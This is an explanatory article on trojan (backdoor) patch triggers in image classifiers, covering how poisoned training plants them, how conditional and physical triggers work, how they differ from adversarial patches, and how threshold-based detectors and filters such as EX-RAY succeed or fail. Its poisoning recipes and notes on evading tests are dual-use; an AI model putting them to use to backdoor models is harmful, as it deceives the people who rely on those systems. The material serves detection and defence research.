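# Trojan patch triggers in image classifiers and the threshold tests that detect them

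## Image classifiers, poisoned training and the two errors of a detector

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of road sign or names of employees. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on labelled examples. A trojan, or backdoor, is extra behaviour that someone has trained or written into the network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A trigger patch is a trigger that occupies a small region of the image, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a few bright pixels in a corner. The patch makes an otherwise normal classifier output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. Since 2017 researchers have built many tests for trojans. Many of these tests compute a number from an image, a group of images or a model, and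 raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold.

### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. The first attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used a small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images at 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is 784 brightness values. The first layer slides 16 filters, each 5 pixels square, across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Averaging over neighbouring positions then shrinks the maps. A second layer of 32 filters detects combinations of those patterns, a further layer combines the results into 512 numbers, and the last layer turns those into ten class scores. The softmax function rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people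 read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest number.

Every layer does much the same arithmetic. It multiplies the previous layer's outputs (the activations, aᵢ₋₁) by weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ, and applies a simple non-linear function φ to the result, which gives aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The 512 numbers just before the output layer are the image's features. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) write the network as F(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ turns the image x into its feature vector and f₂ turns the feature vector into a class. This split matters for detection because f₂ receives only the features, so a trigger can change the label only by changing them. Gu and colleagues found neurons in the last convolutional (filter) layer of a road-sign network that were active only when the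 trigger was in the picture.

Training sets the network's weights. The trainer takes images with known labels, uses a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of its accuracy on new ones, and practitioners hold some labelled images back. They use a validation set to make decisions, such as which settings to keep or whether to accept a model at all, and a test set to take a final measurement after those decisions. Papers on backdoors use the two terms loosely. For a detector, it matters only that neither set was used in training and, usually, that the defender trusts the images to be free of triggers. A model's clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images it classifies correctly, which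 was 99.5% for the honestly trained digit classifier.

### How a trojan gets in, and what the defender holds

An attacker can plant a trojan in a classifier just by adding images to its training set. Usually the attacker adds the trigger to some images, labels them with the target class and mixes them in with the rest. In the clean-label variant, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Training lowers the loss by fitting these images along with the others, and because the trigger is the feature they reliably share, the model learns to associate it with the target class.

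Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker needs few images to plant a backdoor. Their attacker has never seen the model or any genuine training images, and could be someone on the team that labels photographs for a door-entry system. They pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto the faces in 57 photographs and added these to a training set of around 600,000 images. After training, the model identified more than 90% of the faces with those glasses as the person the attacker had picked.

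That is about one image in ten thousand across the whole training set, but a much larger share of the target's own class. The dataset covers 1,283 people, with an average of fewer than 500 photographs each, so 57 extra images would make up roughly a tenth of an average person's class. A "10% poisoning rate" can mean two very different attacks, because papers calculate the rate in both ways. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole training set, whereas Guo and colleagues divide it by the size of the target class.

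The defender here is the person who trained the model. They have the model's weights, the full training set (including the poisoned images) and often a small set of trusted clean images for each class, but they don't know which training images are poisoned.

Large networks are expensive to train, so a user may outsource the job by sending the network's design and a training set to a cloud provider, which returns the trained weights. Gu and colleagues assume that a malicious provider can do anything during training, including adding images, changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand. The user then runs the returned model on a validation set that the provider has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. As the defender, the user has the model, the clean validation images and the original training data. The training data does not help the user find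 the poisoned images, because the provider added them only to its own copy.

A defender who downloads or buys a finished model has the model and whatever clean images they can collect, but seldom the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, imagine an attacker who downloads a self-driving network that a company has published, implants a trojan and republishes it. The attacker doesn't need the company's training data, because the method works backwards from the network to construct artificial images that the network assigns strongly to each class. It then retrains part of the network on those images with and without the trigger, which takes minutes to hours. The seller can also be the attacker. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, consider a vendor who trains a face-recognition network to accept a spy as an employee. Reese, Kulp-McDowall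 and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, say the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because defenders seldom have the training data.

Other routes for a backdoor attack include tampered software libraries, training shared among many participants, and changes to a model already in use (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*). Some defenders can't inspect the model's internals and see only its outputs for the inputs they send. In all of these settings, Abad and colleagues assume that the defender has a trusted clean dataset, which they describe as standard in the literature. That assumption may not hold, because model repositories often supply a validation set alongside the model, and someone who relies on it is trusting the same source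 for both.

### Why clean validation misses a trojan

Measuring accuracy on held-out images, the natural check on a suspicious model, fails to detect a trojan when none of the images contains the trigger. Accuracy depends only on the model's outputs for the images in the set, so a trojaned model that classifies clean images the same way as an untampered one gets exactly the same score. Adding more clean images makes the measurement more precise, but the trojaned behaviour still never occurs.

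Attackers choose triggers that genuine images are unlikely to contain. Gu and colleagues put theirs in the bottom right corner of the digit images after checking that this corner was always dark in the genuine ones. Across 90 versions of a one-pixel attack, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, and in some versions it was slightly lower. Even if one image in a validation set of 10,000 happened to contain the trigger and was misclassified as a result, the measured accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

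Trojaning sometimes reduces clean accuracy more noticeably. In the experiments of Liu, Ma and colleagues, the trojaned models made on average 2.35% more errors on the original data. Someone with the original model and the right test images could notice this. But some of the trojaned models scored higher than the originals on a public dataset, so a buyer comparing them on that dataset would have preferred the trojaned model. Buyers often can't make such a comparison. Liu, Xie and Srivastava point out that a buyer has no trusted reference copy of the network, and that an odd output is not in itself a sign of malice, since every network makes occasional mistakes.

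So clean images are still useful, but the defender has to do more than measure accuracy on them. The defender can alter the images, search for a patch that changes their predicted class, or check which wrong classes the errors fall into.

### Backdoors and trojans

Gu and colleagues released BadNets in August 2017 and used the terms "backdoored neural network" and "backdoor trigger". In December, Chen and colleagues explained the analogy with ordinary software, where a backdoor lets in anyone who knows a secret password while the system behaves normally for everyone else. One of their triggers, a cartoon or random noise blended faintly over the entire picture, is hard to see but is not a patch.

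The other name, "trojan", was applied to neural networks by 2013, in work on a "neural network trojan" in which the network's outputs encoded malicious computer commands. In October 2017, Liu, Xie and Srivastava wrote of "neural Trojans", after hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that stay inactive until some rare condition occurs. Liu, Ma and colleagues, who cite the 2013 work, used the term "trojan trigger" in a paper that came out as a Purdue University technical report in 2017 and then at a network-security symposium in February 2018. Reese and colleagues list that paper next to BadNets among the founding works of the field. For image classifiers, "trojan" and "backdoor" now mean the same thing.

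### False alarms, misses and the ROC curve

A detector can flag a clean item, which is a false positive, or pass a triggered or trojaned one, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of triggered or trojaned items that it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to any fixed total.

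Take an invented detector that gives every image a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and run it on 100 triggered and 1,000 clean images. How many it flags depends on the threshold:

| Alarm when the score exceeds | Triggered images flagged (of 100) | Clean images flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
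| 0.4 | 99 | 300 | 99% | 30% |

A lower threshold catches more triggers but also wrongly flags more clean images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no score exceeds it, to the top right, where it is so low that every score does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners.

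The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Joining the invented detector's three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.97, but a user who can tolerate only 0.5% false positives would still miss 40 of the 100 triggered images. Papers that report only the area leave out the error rates at the threshold a user would choose, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem.

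An early detector shows why the false positive rate matters so much. Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained decision trees to distinguish handwritten digits, the legitimate inputs, from printed digits, which served as triggers. These triggers were whole images rather than patches. The trees caught 99.8% of the triggers but also flagged 12.2% of the legitimate images. If one incoming image in a thousand carried a trigger, then out of a million images the detector would rightly flag 998 and wrongly flag about 122,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Someone cleaning a large training set might accept losing an eighth of the good images, but a building would switch off a detector that turned away an eighth of its employees at the door.

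The true positive rate is also easily confused with the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. The attack success rate measures how well the trigger works on the model, not how well a detector performs, so a trigger that works 99% of the time may be very easy or nearly impossible to detect.

### An image, a batch or a model

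The items in those counts can be single images, groups of images or whole models. An input-level test checks one image, typically one that has just arrived at a working system. A batch-level test computes its statistic from a group, such as all the training images of one class, and flags the group or some of its members. A validation-level test checks a whole model using its behaviour on held-out images, so a false positive means rejecting a clean model.

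Researchers classify these defences differently. Guo and colleagues divide them into sample-level, training-dataset-level and model-level defences, which correspond fairly closely to the input, batch and validation levels. Gao and colleagues classify them by whether inspection happens offline or online and whether it examines data or the model. Abad and colleagues group them by whether they are applied before, during or after training, and place nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed in the last group. They also classify defences separately by task, distinguishing the detection of malicious samples from the detection of backdoors in models. Some methods for assessing a model fall outside the validation level. For example, several of the TrojAI detectors that Reese and colleagues describe look for statistical anomalies in the weights and never run the model on an image.

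The tests a defender can run depend largely on whether they have the training data. Someone who trained a model on collected data can search that data for poisoned images before anyone uses the model. A user who outsourced the training or downloaded the model has no poisoned images to search, so they must either evaluate the model using clean images or check inputs as they arrive. If they check inputs, the first triggered image the detector receives will be part of a live attack.

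## When a small patch counts as a backdoor trigger

Putting a patch on an image takes one line of arithmetic. Let x be the original image, and let m and p be two grids of the same size. The mask m marks where the patch goes, and the pattern p holds its colours. The stamped image x' is then, pixel by pixel,

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

A patch trigger changes each pixel to (1 − mask) × old value + mask × pattern value. The pixel keeps its old value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses this formula to describe the BadNets attack. A mask value between 0 and 1 makes the patch semi-transparent. For example, if the pixel's brightness is 0.4, the pattern's is 1 and the mask is 0.8, the new brightness is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues,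 2020) uses a mask value of 0.8 for some of its triggers, which resemble a clear plastic sticker on a road sign.

There is no agreed limit on how large a "small" patch may be. A 4×4 patch on a 32×32 image covers 1.6% of the pixels. Nguyen and Tran require only that the mask's average value be far below 1. Gu and colleagues' smallest trigger was one pixel out of 784, and Harikumar and colleagues used squares from 2×2 to 8×8 on 32×32 images, or 0.4% to 6.3% of the pixels. The polygons in *image-classification-aug2020* (2020), a collection of models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built for the TrojAI programme, cover between 2% and 25% of the image. A quarter of the image is large for a "small" patch, but the polygon still has an edge, and the pixels outside it don't change.

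### Three conditions for a trojan

A patch is a trigger only if the model contains a trojan that the patch activates. The formula alone doesn't make a patch a trigger, since anyone can stamp a patch on a picture. The usual conditions for a trojan are that the model has high clean accuracy, that the patch has a high attack success rate, and that the link between patch and target class comes from how someone made this particular model.

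Gu and colleagues' formal definition requires the tampered model to pass the user's accuracy check and to output the attacker's chosen label on every input that contains the trigger. That label must also differ from the output of an honestly trained model, so that the tampering can be identified as the cause.

The clean accuracy condition is necessary because, without it, a broken classifier that answers "speed limit" to every picture would count as containing a trojan for any patch, with a perfect success rate. Reese and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in TrojAI, where it can be hard to tell a trojan from bad training when a network consistently misclassifies one category. They tried to reduce the confusion by making the test models as accurate as possible.

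"High" has to mean high compared with an honest model for the same task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes, Harikumar and colleagues' honest networks were 67.1% accurate and their trojaned ones 65.3%. Both figures are poor, but the drop is within the two percentage points they allowed. A model that lost twenty points would still contain the hidden behaviour, but a buyer would be more likely to reject it. The condition therefore excludes broken models and describes an attack that could get past a buyer.

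If we drop the attack success rate instead, every model that somebody tried to poison counts as trojaned, even if the attempt failed. This has caused trouble in practice. In NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* (2020), the first round of TrojAI models, a software bug left six models marked "poisoned" that contained no trigger, and NIST tells users to discard them. A detector that correctly classified those six as clean would have been scored as missing six trojaned models.

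The condition on cause separates trojans from adversarial patches, which work on models nobody tampered with, and from natural triggers, which can arise from ordinary training. Reese and colleagues note that trojans and adversarial examples produce very similar model behaviour, so the definition needs this condition to distinguish them.

It also settles a case that Harikumar and colleagues found. They took ten trojaned road-sign models, each with a 2×2 trigger, and searched each one for working patches from 50 random starting points. Only some of the patches they found resembled the attacker's trigger, but all worked equally well. The same kind of search on clean models never came close to finding a working patch. The tampering therefore probably made the extra patches work, and I see no reason not to call them triggers just because the attacker hadn't planned them.

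### Counting successes

The attack success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class because counting them would inflate the rate. Suppose 10,000 test images are split evenly among ten classes and all are stamped with the patch, which moves only 1% of the 9,000 images from the other nine classes into the target class. The attack success rate is 90 / 9,000, or 1%. If the 1,000 target-class images were included and the model still classified them correctly, the rate would be 1,090 / 10,000, or 10.9%, mostly from images the patch did not affect. Correctly classified target-class images alone would produce a rate of about 20% with five classes and about 50% with two.

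Including images from the target class barely changes the score of a strong trigger. A patch that moves 99% of the other images into the target class would score 99.1% with the target class included. This error matters most for weak triggers, where people are most likely to disagree about whether there is a trojan.

Even the properly counted 1% may not be due to the patch, because the model might assign 1% of those images to the target class without it. A fair test compares that rate with the model's rate on the same images without the patch, and with a clean model's rate on the patched images. A patch can also be meant for only one source class. If it moves all 1,000 images of that class to the target class and has no effect on other images, its success rate is 100% on the source class but 11.1% across the nine non-target classes.

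### How training builds the link

Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of a training set of 50,000 images, divided equally into ten classes. The attacker stamps 2,500 images with the patch and relabels them as the target class. Gu and colleagues add stamped copies and keep the originals, whereas Nguyen and Tran describe replacing images at random with a set probability. If all 2,500 come from the other nine classes, the target class grows from 5,000 images to 7,500 either way, and a third of those carry the patch.

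At first, the loss on the stamped images is high because a stamped dog with the label "aeroplane" still looks like a dog. Training could reduce the loss by memorising 2,500 separate exceptions, but it is easier to learn the single rule that the patch means aeroplane. Every stamped image pushes the weights towards that rule, while thousands of clean dogs with the label "dog" counteract any push to treat fur or ears as signs of an aeroplane.

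In an invented example, a neuron outputs 1 when the patch is present and 0 when it is absent, and training has given it a connection of weight 12 to the aeroplane score. A dog picture scores 9 for dog and 1 for aeroplane without the patch, because the neuron adds nothing. Adding the patch raises the aeroplane score to 13, so the classifier outputs aeroplane. The same few weights therefore produce the high success rate and leave accuracy on clean images unchanged.

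The patch has to boost the target class enough to outweigh the features of the true class. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as overfitting to the trigger, which produces unusually large activations inside the network.

Real networks contain something like the invented neuron. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in their road-sign networks, only the trigger neurons in the last filter layer. They attribute this to the signs, and so the patches, appearing at many sizes and angles, which requires the network to build its patch detector over several layers.

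*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of cause. It studies vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and process them as a sequence. The researchers knew the trigger, so they ran the same images through each model with and without it and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer. The result was a list of numbers, called a direction, that represented the trigger. Across 33 trojaned models, adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the models assign 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Removing the direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Some of the 33 models had triggers other than patches, so the finding isn't specific to patches.

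A small, constant pattern is especially easy to learn. A 5×5 filter can cover a whole 4×4 patch, and if the patch never moves, the network has to detect it in only one place. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, tested the effect of position by training 2,160 digit classifiers to read a stamped 4 as a 5. A model passed if it reached 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered data. For one of their two patterns, without rotation, all 45 models passed at a 5% poisoning rate when the patch stayed put, and 41 of 45 passed when it moved. At a 50% rate, 43 passed with the fixed patch and only 6 with the moving one. But Harikumar and colleagues trained patches to work anywhere in the image and still averaged over 99% success, so a fixed position isn't necessary.

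Li and colleagues planted a 3×3 patch trigger in a CIFAR-10 model using 100 stamped images from each of nine source classes, a poisoning rate of 1.8%. A trigger that slightly warps the whole picture needed 900 images per class to be similarly effective.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues used two triggers on the digit classifier, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. In one attack, they chose a source digit and a target digit, and they tested all 90 pairs with the single pixel. The least successful pair, 1 read as 5, failed on 0.09% of stamped images. In a second attack, every digit was to be read as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit to produce the attacker's intended label. It produced that label on more than 99% of stamped images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

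Gu and colleagues also varied the share of stamped images in the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images, and the attack already worked at 10%. In some cases they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the trigger.

In their road-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American signs and a network that locates the sign and then classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to fit each sign. They trained a separate network for each trigger to classify stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs.

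| Trigger in training | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack was easier to notice than the averages suggest. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, and a user who checked each class separately might well have questioned the drop.

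In another attack, the yellow square made the tampered network assign any sign to a randomly chosen wrong class. That network classified only 1.3% of stamped signs correctly. The untampered network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stamped ones, so the square lowered accuracy somewhat even without a trojan.

In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether a trojan survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. They retrained the final layers of the tampered network on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of stamped ones correctly, while a network built from an untampered original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. They then strengthened the trojan before retraining by multiplying the weights into the trigger neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on stamped ones. The patch here lowers accuracy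 without forcing a particular class, which is a looser criterion for success than the attack success rate.

### Triggers with conditions, and several in one model

In the first round of NIST's TrojAI, each model classified five kinds of invented road sign, and half the models had a simple trigger, a single-colour polygon at a particular place on the sign. The second round added triggers that attack one class, two classes or all of them. In December 2020, *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced models with several triggers at once and triggers that fire only under certain conditions.

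Making a trigger conditional takes extra work. If every stamped training image has the target label, the simplest rule for the network to learn is that the patch means the target class, whatever else is in the picture. Reese and colleagues wanted some patches to work on only one source class, so they also stamped images from other classes and left the correct labels on them. The patch alone no longer predicted the label, so the network had to learn that the patch changes a class 2 sign's label to class 3 but has no effect on other signs.

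Other TrojAI triggers depend on place or colour. One might work only at the bottom left of the sign, or only in red. A model could have up to four triggers, each with a source class and a target class. Two could share a source class, so that a red polygon turned class 2 into class 3 and a blue one turned it into class 4. Four was a practical limit, because each added trigger raised the risk of accidental misclassifications.

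A backdoor can be set to respond only when the patch appears on a certain class, in a certain corner and in a certain shade. A defender who tests the right patch under other conditions will see a normal model and may conclude that the patch is harmless. Limiting the trigger to one source class also enlarges the search, because a ten-class model has ten possible target classes but 90 pairs of source and target.

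### Stickers and other real objects

The stamping formula describes a digital edit. In a physical attack, the attacker puts an object in the scene, so light, distance and camera angle change how the patch looks in the photo. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although the triggers in its training images were all digitally added squares. This shows that a trigger learned from digital edits can work as a real object, but one sign is little evidence of how often this happens.

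An attacker can train the patch to work anywhere, as Harikumar and colleagues did, so that nobody has to place the sticker precisely. The object used as a trigger should be rare in normal scenes and, as Karra and colleagues point out, the attacker must be able to produce it at will. It can be visible as long as it doesn't arouse suspicion, like the bird in the sky that Li and colleagues give as an example.

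### Borderline cases

Whether a patch that works 30% of the time counts as a backdoor trigger depends on the definition. Taken literally, Gu and colleagues' formal definition requires success on every triggered input, a standard their own road-sign attacks don't meet. Harikumar and colleagues set the bar at 99%, and Karra and colleagues let the attacker choose the required rate. Karayalçin and colleagues report partial success in practice, with triggers working only about 40–70% of the time on some vision transformers that had 1% of their training images poisoned.

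A patch that works on only 30% of images should still count as a trojan trigger if poisoning caused the effect. That rate can be enough for an attacker who gets several tries. If each attempt used a different picture and succeeded independently, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The average may also hide a perfectly reliable trigger, since a patch that works on every image from three of nine source classes, and on no others, has a 33% success rate. A 30% rate doesn't by itself show that poisoning was the cause. Showing that requires knowing how the model was trained or comparing it with clean models.

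Clean-label poisoning, which stamps only target-class images, also produces trojans. The conditions don't require a false label in the training set, and the test is still whether the patch moves images from other classes into the target class. These attacks are harder to carry out because the network can learn to classify a stamped aeroplane from the aeroplane itself, without using the patch. Li and colleagues say the attacker may have to obscure the object's features with noise or poison a large share of the images, and either can make the attack more conspicuous. TrojAI's conditional triggers also involve correctly labelled stamped images, but those come from classes outside the target and teach the network when to ignore the patch.

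Nguyen and Tran built a trojan with a different trigger for every image. A second network generates a pattern for each image. They also trained the classifier on images carrying patterns made for other images, and these kept their correct labels. The attack success rate was above 99% on all three datasets they tried, while the classifier still got 88% to 97% of images right when the pattern was made for a different image. The attack meets all the conditions for a trojan, but no single patch acts as the trigger, so an attacker couldn't print it on a sticker in advance.

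Triggers that cover the whole image are also trojans, but they aren't patches. The stamping formula can still describe some of them. Li and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into images at 15% strength, which means the mask is 0.15 everywhere and no longer picks out a region. The formula can't describe the photo filters in NIST's second round with any fixed pattern, because the filters change the colours of the entire picture and each new pixel value depends on the old one. Reese and colleagues single out these filters as a challenge to detection methods that search for a compact patch.

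## How a trojan trigger differs from an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is an image region that an attacker optimises against a trained classifier that nobody has tampered with. Like a trigger patch, it makes the classifier output a class of the attacker's choice when it appears in a picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues demonstrated one as a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). VGG16, a standard image classifier, classified their photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

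### Optimising a patch against a finished model

Most earlier attacks on trained classifiers made tiny changes across a whole image. The attacker takes an image x, chooses a target class ŷ and searches for an altered image that raises the network's probability for ŷ without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. The changes are hard to see, but the attacker usually has to repeat the search for each new image.

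Brown and colleagues removed the limit on how much a pixel may change and confined the change to a patch. They then looked for a single patch that would work in many pictures, at many positions and sizes:

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

A(p, x, l, t) is the image made by rotating or rescaling the patch p with a transformation t and pasting it into image x at location l. Pr(ŷ | A) is the probability the network assigns to the target class ŷ for that image. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, and argmax picks the patch with the highest average.

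The logarithm heavily penalises placements where the patch fails. Suppose one patch gets a target probability of 0.9 in half of all placements and 0.01 in the other half, while another gets 0.4 everywhere. The first has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.4, but the lower average log-probability, −2.36 against −0.92, so the optimisation selects the second. It therefore tends to produce patches that don't depend on a particular background or position.

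The search for an adversarial patch uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, to adjust the patch's pixels without changing the network's weights. In poisoning, training adjusts the weights until the network responds to a fixed patch.

Brown and colleagues believe an adversarial patch works because of how classification tasks are set up. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most salient. An optimised patch can be more salient to the network than any real object.

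"Adversarial Patch" reports tests on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers optimised one patch against all five networks together and others against a single network. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch against four networks and tried it on the fifth, which they had not used in the optimisation. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images. The paper plots success against size without listing the percentages, but it reports that the optimised patches were far more effective than the toaster picture, and that reliable success in the black-box test required a much larger patch than an attack fitted to one image at one position. By comparison, another group had fooled a network on most 32×32 images by changing a single pixel, or 0.1%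 of the image, though that attack counted any wrong class as a success and could use a different pixel for each image.

### Comparing the two patches

| | Trigger patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the pattern | The attacker, before or during training | An optimisation run against the finished model |
| What the attacker changes | The model's weights, usually through its training images | Only the picture |
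| Effect on another, honestly trained model | Usually close to chance | Sometimes substantial |
| Success at a small size | Close to 100% if the poisoning works | Depends on the weaknesses the model already has |

An attacker can partly control how an adversarial patch looks. Brown and colleagues shaped theirs like a peace sign and penalised departures from a tie-dye pattern during optimisation, and the patch kept much of its effectiveness. But its details still had to come from the optimisation, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data can choose a simple trigger such as a yellow square.

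In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested planted triggers on clean models. These models assigned triggered images to the target class about 10% of the time with ten classes, 1% with 100 classes and 0.5% with 200 classes, the rates expected from guessing. In a poisoned ten-class model, a white 3×3 square in the corner had a 97.3% success rate.

An adversarial patch may keep some of its effect when the defender trains a new model from scratch. Brown and colleagues' black-box test was in one way harder than retraining, because the fifth network differed in design as well as weights. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for robustness to adversarial patches, also relies on transfer between models. Its patches are optimised on a group of models so that they mislead other models too. But when Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a commercial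 image-recognition app, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

A patch that works on many separately trained models is weak evidence that someone tampered with any one of them. A patch that works on only one model is stronger evidence of tampering, but it could also be an adversarial patch that fits that model's particular weights.

A poisoner has an advantage over the maker of an adversarial patch of the same size, because the poisoner can change the network's weights. Abad and colleagues' 3×3 square covers 0.2% of a 64×64 image, and it reached 99.6% success in a poisoned network with 200 classes. The maker of an adversarial patch has to find a weakness the network already has, and the smallest patch that works varies greatly in size between models.

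### Can behaviour alone separate them?

A trigger patch and an adversarial patch are both small image regions that make a classifier output a particular class. Because both patches have this effect, a tester who sees only the model's behaviour arguably can't know whether someone planted that behaviour.

The TrojAI programme supports the first premise in practice. Reese and colleagues point out that when a detector finds a strongly misleading patch, it could have found either a trojan or an adversarial example. The programme's test team tried to make the two easier to distinguish by training many of its models to resist adversarial examples. This adversarial training fits a model to images that contain small, deliberately misleading changes but keep their correct labels. False positives remained a problem throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to build filters to remove them.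 Many came from ordinary misclassification rather than adversarial patches.

The premise is only that the two patches have the same kind of effect, so they may still differ in size or reliability. For a strict proof, suppose an honest model and a tampered model gave the same output for every possible image. Every behavioural test would then classify both models the same way and be wrong about one of them. So no behavioural test can be right about every possible model, though this doesn't show that such pairs are common.

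Finding a patch as small and reliable as a planted trigger is strong evidence of a trojan only if models trained without a trojan rarely have such patches. Suppose one model in 100 is trojaned, and a search finds such a patch in 95% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the search would flag 95 trojaned ones and 495 clean ones, so only 16% of the alarms would be correct. If it found such patches in only 0.1% of clean models, about 90% of the alarms would be correct.

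A tester often has more than the success rate to work with, and this can provide evidence about why the patch works. A tester with the weights can compare internal features, and one with the training set may find the stamped images there. If several clean models for the same task are available, the tester can also try the patch on those.

### Natural triggers in honest models

A natural trigger is a small pattern that acts like a trigger patch in a model nobody poisoned. An adversarial patch that works on most images of a class is also a natural trigger. But a natural trigger can also be a recognisable part of an object from the target class, found without any optimisation.

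*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a trigger in an ordinary ImageNet model. A 25×25 patch in the corner of the image made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. Such triggers seem unavoidable when two classes are very similar, because the model has to use small differences to tell them apart.

Many models in the second round of TrojAI had this problem. In one clean model, two classes of invented road sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. Liu and colleagues scanned the model with ABS, which uses trigger reconstruction. This method uses optimisation to search for a small patch that can make the model assign images to a given class. ABS found a patch resembling the target sign's symbol and reported the clean model as trojaned. Liu and colleagues report that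 up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

That percentage depends on how large a patch the scanner may use. The planted polygons in the round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner limited to small patches would miss the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, false positives rose sharply, and at 3,200 pixels ABS could flag over 400 of the 552 clean models.

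#### Filtering by features

EX-RAY is a filter that checks whether a patch found by a scanner works by imitating the target class. Let V be the class the patch attacks and T the target class. The filter first finds the smallest set of neurons in a late layer whose values distinguish V from T. Replacing those neurons' values on V images with their values on T images must make the model output T, and the reverse replacement must make it output V. The filter then finds the corresponding set for V images with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap substantially, it classifies the patch as natural.

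For the blue octagons, the neurons that respond to "blue" and "octagon" have similar values in both classes, so the first set consists mainly of neurons that respond to the central symbol. The natural trigger changes many of these same neurons. A neuron that responds only to a planted purple polygon is inactive in clean images of both classes, so copying its value between them has no effect, and the neuron appears only in the second set.

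Measuring the distance between the patched images' features and those of the target class doesn't work as well. Liu and colleagues expected this distance to be smaller for a natural trigger than for a trojan trigger, but in their example it was 0.74 for the clean octagon model and 0.59 for a trojaned model. The distance is computed over all neurons, including many that have little to do with the choice between the two classes.

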